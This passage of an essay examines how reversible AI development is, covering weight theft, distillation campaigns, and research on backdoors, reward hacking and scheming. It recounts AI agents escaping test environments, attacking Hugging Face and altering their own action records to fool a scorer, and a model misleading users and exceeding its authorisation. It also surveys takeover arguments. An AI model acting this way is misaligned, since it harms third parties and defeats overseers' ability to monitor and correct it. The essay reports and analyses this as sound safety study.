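| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

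The RAND team recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. In a later guide, RAND similarly advised developers to isolate training systems from other networks and give each employee only the access their job requires. The 2024 team judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited this judgement in giving level 5 as an example of a precaution that a company might be unable to take alone.

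Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied stricter security to its most capable models, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in less than three hours, but at 1 megabyte a second it would take nearly twelve days, which gives security staff more time to notice. Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would stop the most capable states or a sophisticated insider, so it is claiming roughly level 3 security, with an exception for such insiders.

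RAND based its levels on teams of human hackers. If AI agents can do much of the work of a hundred-person team, a criminal group may be able to carry out an attack that used to require a state agency. A company that kept all its 2024 security measures could then be less secure than it was that year.

Members of Congress have asked AI companies about their security. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they managed insider threats, and whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats. Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the laboratories on September 30, 2026. Reuters reported at the time that there were few known thefts.

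That record may not mean much, because we mostly hear about thefts when the files appear in public. Hackers stole image models from the company NovelAI in 2022, and the files spread online. In January 2024, an early version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked it. A government that stole a model to use it would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

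The owner may not notice a theft. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. He took documents about chips and data centres, not weights. Prosecutors said he began uploading them in May 2022, and Google discovered it only in December 2023. A company that does notice may not tell the public. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

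### What can be done after a theft

A company that discovers a theft has to find out which files the thief took and how, then fix the weakness the thief used so they can't return for the next version. It can test its own copy as an attacker would, with the safeguards removed, to learn what the thief can now do. It can then warn governments and the likely targets. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use it to find them before the thief does and get them repaired.

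The police may be able to seize a thief's computers if they can identify and reach the thief, but they can't do this to a foreign intelligence service. Governments can make the stolen model harder to run by restricting sales of advanced chips and asking cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of them, though this does little against a state that already has enough chips.

Deleting the owner's copy after a theft doesn't help, because the thief's copy works without it. It would also prevent the company from studying what the thief has, and defenders would lose a tool as good as the attacker's. Deletion protects against theft only if it happens before the theft, for example when a company destroys old checkpoints it no longer needs.

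Replacing the hosted model is more useful. If the thief has used the stolen weights to find prompts that defeat the safeguards, many of those prompts may fail against the new one. This makes the hosted service safer, but the thief can still run the old model.

### How distillation works

Distillation doesn't require anyone to break into the developer's servers. AI companies use it legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company can do the same with a competitor's model in five steps:

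1. It gets access, often through many accounts or a reseller if the developer doesn't sell to it directly.
2. It writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software, and varies them thousands of times.
3. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
4. It discards bad examples, for instance by running the code in each answer and keeping only the answers that work.
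5. It fine-tunes its own model, the "student", to give answers like those of the original model, the "teacher".

In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the next word, or piece of a word, in the teacher's answer. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises p to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.22. A developer that distils its own model can also show the student the probability the teacher gave to every other word. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so the student learns less from each answer.

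A developer can also use the teacher model as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could use such grades to train its own model by trial and error, without copying any particular answer.

The student learns its own weights rather than receiving the teacher's. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did recover one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending them carefully chosen queries, but not the rest of either model.

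Withdrawing a model does not stop people from training new models on answers already collected from it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers bought about 52,000 worked examples from OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them to make a model called Alpaca. Stanford took down its public demonstration of Alpaca about a week later because of the cost and the model's errors. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the 52,000 examples are still online, and anyone can train a new model on them.

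### The accusations against Chinese companies

In a letter dated June 10, 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported Anthropic's figures of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

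This comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than an ordinary programmer might send. Anthropic says it detects campaigns by looking for the same kinds of request across many accounts, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Banning accounts does little good because the resellers replace each one they lose, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once.

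Anthropic accused three other companies in February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) covers a later report in which Anthropic named seven companies and gave much higher figures.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February post or June letter | Exchanges in its later report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
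| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure in Infobae's account |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.AI | Not accused | 3.4 million (June and July) |

At least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges are missing from the June figure. Either the copying sped up after Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic had missed much of it. Neither explanation suggests that a developer can easily stop a campaign after finding it.

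Not every exchange became a training example. The resellers mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot may have saved those answers too, but the figures don't show how many it used for training.

In September, the US government made its own accusations in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these firms' strategy.

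The advisory contains at least one mistake about dates. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The mistake doesn't show that the broader accusation is false, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. But outsiders can't check the account records behind either claim.

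The firms have said little in reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the next day. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

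Tian is right that the practice isn't confined to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its models' output to train those of his company xAI. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, saying it trained Claude on their lyrics without a licence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic says this was fair use. These disputes affect how much sympathy the American companies deserve, but a developer loses control of its model's answers no matter who copies them.

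### What distillation copies well and badly

Distillation works well for skills that a written answer demonstrates. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from R1, to train a much smaller model with 32 billion weights. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead, the model solved 47 percent. DeepSeek owned both models, so it didn't need fake accounts to get the answers, but a competitor with equally good answers could expect a similar benefit.

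Facts are harder to copy, because a set of answers contains only a small part of the teacher model's knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But although the copies had learned to sound like ChatGPT, they had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the examples didn't cover. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

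Fluent answers can make a copy seem closer to the original than it is. Alpaca had produced a similarly flattering result when its makers compared it with text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

A company therefore needs a strong base model before it can benefit much from a competitor's answers, and pretraining one still takes many chips. The White House acknowledged these limits when it accused Chinese groups of distillation in April 2026. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, believes the copiers can't reproduce the American models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's weaker results in the simulated network attack are consistent with his view.

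Safeguards also copy poorly when a company trains its model on another model's answers. A company that wants coding skills has no reason to collect refusals, and it can delete any it receives. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is sound because the distilled model learns only from the examples its trainer chooses.

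### How much a developer can still take back

Developers can make distillation slower and less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the agencies' suggestions. Companies should check customers' identities more strictly and look for accounts that run continuously. They can also show suspected copiers less of the model's reasoning, or send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer misidentified as a copier would then pay for worse answers without knowing why.

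No developer can completely prevent others from copying a model through its answers, because the qualities that make an answer useful to a customer also make it a good training example. Many developers hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder. According to Infobae, Alibaba got around this restriction by adding to every request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered.

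The law offers little help once a model has been stolen or copied. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that current export controls don't cover large-scale distillation. Anthropic has asked Congress to penalise the companies that do it. According to Lawfare, the government's plans are unlikely to worry China's laboratories much.

A court or regulator could order a company to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Such an order is probably the closest thing to reversing distillation, but it works only if the regulator can enforce it against the company and the company hasn't published the model.

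Withdrawing a model early limits how many answers a competitor can collect, though perhaps not by enough to prevent copying. Alibaba's campaign reached almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. At that rate, a competitor could have collected nearly 9 million in the three days before Anthropic first withdrew Fable 5, about eleven times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its small models. Competitors can also switch to a new model quickly. Anthropic says that when it released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

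Restrictions on what the hosted model will answer also limit what a competitor can collect. If filters block questions about making pathogens, a competitor who asks them gets no useful training data. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found the model's defences too difficult to get past, and turned to an older model. Filters are less useful for protecting general skills such as programming, because developers want to sell those skills, which also make a model better at hacking.

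A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it can only partly take back the abilities that the model's answers have revealed. If it is worried about those abilities, it has to restrict access before it accepts its first customers, for example by admitting only organisations whose identity it has checked. This wouldn't stop a dishonest customer, but it would make opening thousands of accounts much harder.

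The security agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had little time to use the data. If the agencies are right, some of Fable 5's capabilities are now in a model that anyone can download, and neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can withdraw it.

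## Training and internally testing a dangerous model

A developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps control of every copy can lock the weights away, return to an earlier checkpoint or delete the model. But developers now let models act on real computers during training and testing, and some of what the models do there cannot be undone. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

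### The dispute over training

*Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) ranks the stages of development by risk. Training ranks lowest, followed by testing and internal use, then ordinary hosted release. Systems that run or learn continuously rank highest. The survey was written at the consultancy Gladstone AI and had funding from the US State Department.

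The ranking largely follows how many people and systems a model can reach. As they describe it, a model in training produces outputs that an algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Only an extremely capable model, in their view, could use those outputs to influence anything else. Testing also exposes the model to staff, who might leak it or be persuaded by it to give it more access, and release exposes it to everyone else.

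METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes the opposing case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Before any release, a thief could take the model, employees could secretly use it for their own ends, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company. METR calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or public release. Closing a public service ends misuse by its customers, but a developer that stops training still has weights that someone can steal.

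The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes a similar argument in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Researchers may build a dangerous model on purpose to study it, much as some virologists make viruses more dangerous. They may also build one by accident and discover the danger only in tests. A company would probably not choose to release such a model, but someone could still steal it, or the company could release it by mistake.

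The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harris and colleagues ask how much risk each stage brings, and they accept that a thief could take a model at any point in training. METR asks whether the danger goes away when the developer stops. Even a small risk adds up over time. A stored model with a 2 percent chance of theft each year would have about an 18 percent chance of being stolen within ten years.

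METR's comparison leaves out deleting the model, which would end the risk of theft if no one had already stolen it. The disagreement about theft therefore depends on whether a company would delete a model it had paid to build.

METR wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities, test for them earlier, secure the weights before building anything stronger, and tell the public more. CFG goes further and wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop. That would prevent an irreversible mistake, but regulators would have to rely on forecasts and results from smaller models, because they couldn't test a model before it was built.

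In 2023, the worry that a model might act on its own during training was mostly theoretical. Developers have since begun training models as agents, which work through tasks alone by writing and running commands on a computer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it didn't plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents apart and, for many tasks, off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

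An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people responsible for security incidents didn't understand its importance. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on June 27 led staff to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service they had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day the agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

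Rebuilding the service restored the machines but did not change the main model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI had trained it during weeks when agents could already reach a message board and the internet. The company later found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions and for contacting each other without authorisation.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove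 confidential details from their report. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents were looking for a way past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

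Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On July 19, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

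Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It told the police and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

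| What the agents reached | What the companies could undo | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | They could cancel and replace them | Anything the agents had already done with them |
| OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster | The lost time and work |
| Hugging Face's source code | The agents' proposed change never reached the live service | No lasting change to the code is known |
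| Private code and data | They could delete the copies they found | Any copy that someone else had already saved |
| Unknown flaws in other companies' software | The makers could repair them | Attacks on customers who don't install the repairs |

The damage was modest for an intrusion on this scale, and the companies could repair most of it. But Hugging Face, which had no say in the test, had to do much of the work. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the problem took much longer to discover than to correct. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack 69 days after the first note between them, while the first containment measures took hours.

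Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may do worse on an incident that looks different.

Other incidents came to light afterwards. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum. In more than 50 cases, agents had posted images that ChatGPT users had supplied to photo-sharing websites. OpenAI can ask those websites to delete the images, but it can't know whether a stranger has saved one.

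METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers, not just OpenAI, acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Pausing training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for any research that let them run code or use tools with access to the internet. It resumed this work piece by piece as it made each environment safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

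Astra, a more capable model, played no part in the attack. But on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold on August 18.

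OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems and to monitor what models write while they reason. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale to check how models behaved and restarted the largest run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

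Pausing training is probably the easiest precaution to reverse, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. OpenAI still reports that pausing brings great cost and delay. If a rival keeps training, the developer may also fall behind in a way that resuming can't undo.

But pausing doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so it helps only if the developer uses the time to change something. OpenAI made changes, but in September it halted training of its most powerful models again. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that an agent had found a loophole in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This was far less serious than breaking into another company, but the new restrictions had still failed.

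### Locking a model away or deleting it

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated Internal Model 1. The model's weights still exist in saved checkpoints, which OpenAI moved into restricted storage. OpenAI also removed the copies it found elsewhere and began changing the keys that protect the checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, stayed available to the public. OpenAI argues that the public version runs with safeguards that were missing from the test.

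Shutting down the model took longer than one might expect, even though only a few employees had used it. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the model's family. On July 25, it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. To delete a model, a company first has to find all of its derived models, checkpoints and backups.

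Deletion would have removed more of the danger than storage does. Nobody can steal a file that no longer exists, and no future manager can decide to use it. But several things survive:

- The base model, if the developer deletes only the version that came out of post-training. It can then repeat the post-training at a fraction of the original cost.
- The method, including the training code, the data and the records of what worked. With enough chips, the same staff could build a similar model again.
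- The knowledge that such a model is possible, which may encourage rivals to try.
- The reason for building it. If customers will pay for agents that keep going when a task is hard, the company still has an incentive to train one.

Deleting a model may therefore only delay its return, and the delay tends to get shorter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a replacement built two years later would need an eighth of the computing power.

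Deletion also destroys evidence. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. They couldn't run a model that OpenAI had erased in July. Stored transcripts show what the agents did, but investigators need the model to find out what it would have done if the tasks had been solvable, or if nobody had set up a message board.

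In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights as a last resort if it could not protect them as well as the model's abilities required, even with temporary measures. It expected to do this rarely. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause for lack of safeguards when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Pausing is less drastic than deletion, so a company that might keep training in those circumstances seems unlikely to destroy a finished model.

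In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released, and of any model its staff make significant use of from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid permanently closing off options, and its reasons included users who value particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

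The two promises would conflict if Anthropic's staff had widely used one of its models and the company then found it couldn't protect the model. Deleting it would leave thieves nothing to steal, but nobody could study or restore it afterwards. As a compromise, a developer could encrypt the only copy, keep it offline and divide the key among several people, so that nobody could use the model alone. The developer could still destroy the key later. This makes sense for a model whose main danger is misuse by a few employees or ordinary thieves. Deletion is safer if the developer expects a leading state agency to try to steal the file and has little use for the model.

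### What OpenAI undid with GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex work more independently. But in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, in some cases using outside tools when this was risky.

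In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting when a task gets hard, both of which OpenAI wants from a model. This kind of persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI cancelled a launch but didn't undo the training. Engadget reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, while it looks for the cause of the problems and uses reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. Digital Trends says only that OpenAI hopes to do this.

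Suppose a base model costs $500 million to train and post-training costs another $50 million. If the developer discards only the post-trained version, it loses $50 million, or about 9 percent of the total. Few companies would discard the base model too without strong evidence that it caused the problem.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's choice. One of the models that broke into its research cluster in July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, which OpenAI says shapes much of a model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra behaved much better in OpenAI's later tests. If post-training accounts for the difference, going back to the base model could remove the fault in GPT-6.1. But OpenAI hadn't yet found the cause when it announced its plans, and a fault that began in pretraining would remain in the base model.

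Cancelling the launch doesn't seem to have delayed the series for long. By December, the UK AI Security Institute had tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Training bad behaviour out

Harris and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a test should delete the model and train it again, or fine-tune it until the signs disappear. They warned that either policy could favour models that hide the ability, because those models pass the test.

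*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In one experiment, the team, led by researchers at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training methods, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and penalties for bad behaviour that testers provoked.

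The hidden behaviour survived, especially in the largest models. The penalties sometimes made matters worse by training a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on testers' other prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop it in ordinary training.

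Later results are more mixed. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse this. Bad behavior that spreads easily in this way may also be easy to correct, at least when the developer knows about it.

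MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a problem closer to OpenAI's. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic used in real training. The model also began to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do so. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked better, because it stopped the cheating from leading to other kinds of misconduct.

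Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against secretly breaking instructions. Covert misconduct fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. However, the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for part of the improvement. The model may therefore behave less well when it does not think it is being tested.

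OpenAI's 2026 results show a large improvement from one model to the next. The company used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulated environment where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had already studied, and it had trained Astra with particular attention to staying within limits. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a model that made no attempts in 300 tests could still have a true rate of nearly 1 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At a rate of 1 percent, 200 out of 20,000 agents would make an attempt, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

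The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that improvements of this kind don't automatically carry over to the next version. Developers have to check each new model for such problems, including behaviour they believe they have already removed.

OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and software that the public ChatGPT uses could make it much less likely to attack its surroundings, sometimes by more than a hundredfold. This changes the model's behavior but not its weights, so it wouldn't restrain someone who stole them.

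Returning to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared is a more certain fix than training the fault out. But as with models that keep learning while in use, it may be hard to tell which checkpoint that is. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run, so there was no single moment when the model became unsafe.

### When training becomes a point of no return

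For a single model, training passes a point of no return if:

- someone outside the developer's control obtains the weights, or the model's agents copy them to a place the developer can't reach;
- the model does something during training or testing that nobody can repair, such as causing a death or exposing secrets;
- other people have trained models on its answers, and the developer can't find or stop them all.

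None of this requires a public release. OpenAI's accounts of the July incident don't describe any theft of Internal Model 1's weights, and the company stopped the models derived from it. The attack didn't put the model beyond recall, but it did have some permanent effects, since Hugging Face can't make anyone forget data they may have seen. If the agents had broken into a hospital and interrupted treatment, OpenAI could have locked the weights away just as easily afterwards, but doing so would have been much less useful because it couldn't have reversed any harm to patients.

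The developer also has to notice the problem before the harm is done. Wijk and colleagues report that agents in the July attack studied how to alter the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had managed to make one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

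Finally, the developer has to be willing to stop. OpenAI could have ended the ExploitGym test on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff decided not to. A company under more pressure might ignore a clearer warning, especially if it was using the model to help build the next one. It might then never undo training that it could have undone.

These conditions help settle part of the dispute between Gladstone AI and METR. In pretraining, a model predicts text and has no tools, so it has little chance to affect anything outside the company. Unless someone steals the weights, the developer can undo that stage by deleting them, which fits Gladstone's ranking. But in reinforcement learning with tools, a model can act on other companies' systems while it is still being trained. On May 13, 2026, two months before the attack, one of OpenAI's agents used a stranger's exposed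 credential during a training run to search Hugging Face for a file. It did no known damage.

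## Points of no return for society as a whole

A company can delete a dangerous model and leave society in about as much danger as before if, for example, four rivals are about to finish similar models. Conversely, Meta never got LLaMA's weights back, but the leak doesn't seem to have changed the course of events. A point of no return for society therefore needs its own definition.

### Too late before anything happens

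In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, defined the point of no return for society as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. He was thinking about career plans. Someone who spends six years training to work on AI safety needs to know whether the work will still be useful by then, and it might stop being useful years before an AI system controls anything.

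Society could pass a point of no return before AI seizes power. A company might build a superhuman system and keep it locked up, at a time when nobody knows how to make such a system safe and rivals will finish their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. The company could still delete its system in an afternoon, but that wouldn't stop its rivals. Alternatively, many weaker systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down. AI persuasion tools might also damage public debate so badly that no government takes the risk seriously.

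A society can pass a point of no return before any damage is visible. If an oil tanker needs three kilometres to stop and is two kilometres from the rocks, braking will no longer save it, even though the hull is intact and the crew may feel safe.

### The argument that there is only one try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a sudden point of no return, which comes when an AI system first becomes able to overpower humanity. Until then, they argue, developers can study their mistakes and try again, but a serious mistake afterward would kill the people who could have studied it. The book's companion page, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, says, "We only get one shot at the clever scheme working."

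Developers can test a scheme on weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case that matters will be somewhat different. For example, testers can offer a weak model only a fake chance to take over, and a stronger model may behave differently when the chance is real. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a change from failures that people can learn from to one that "kills the observer". Even if this change is gradual, the scheme still has to work in conditions where nobody has tried it.

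*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the difficulty with Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Engineers lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Their best guess is that vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could repair the valve, but NASA was able to send another probe three years later.

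The phrase "a single try" may understate the danger, because each sufficiently powerful new system is another try. If each had a 1 percent chance of causing a final catastrophe, 50 such systems would have about a 39 percent chance of causing one.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* replies that developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as when they catch an AI system trying to take over. It adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

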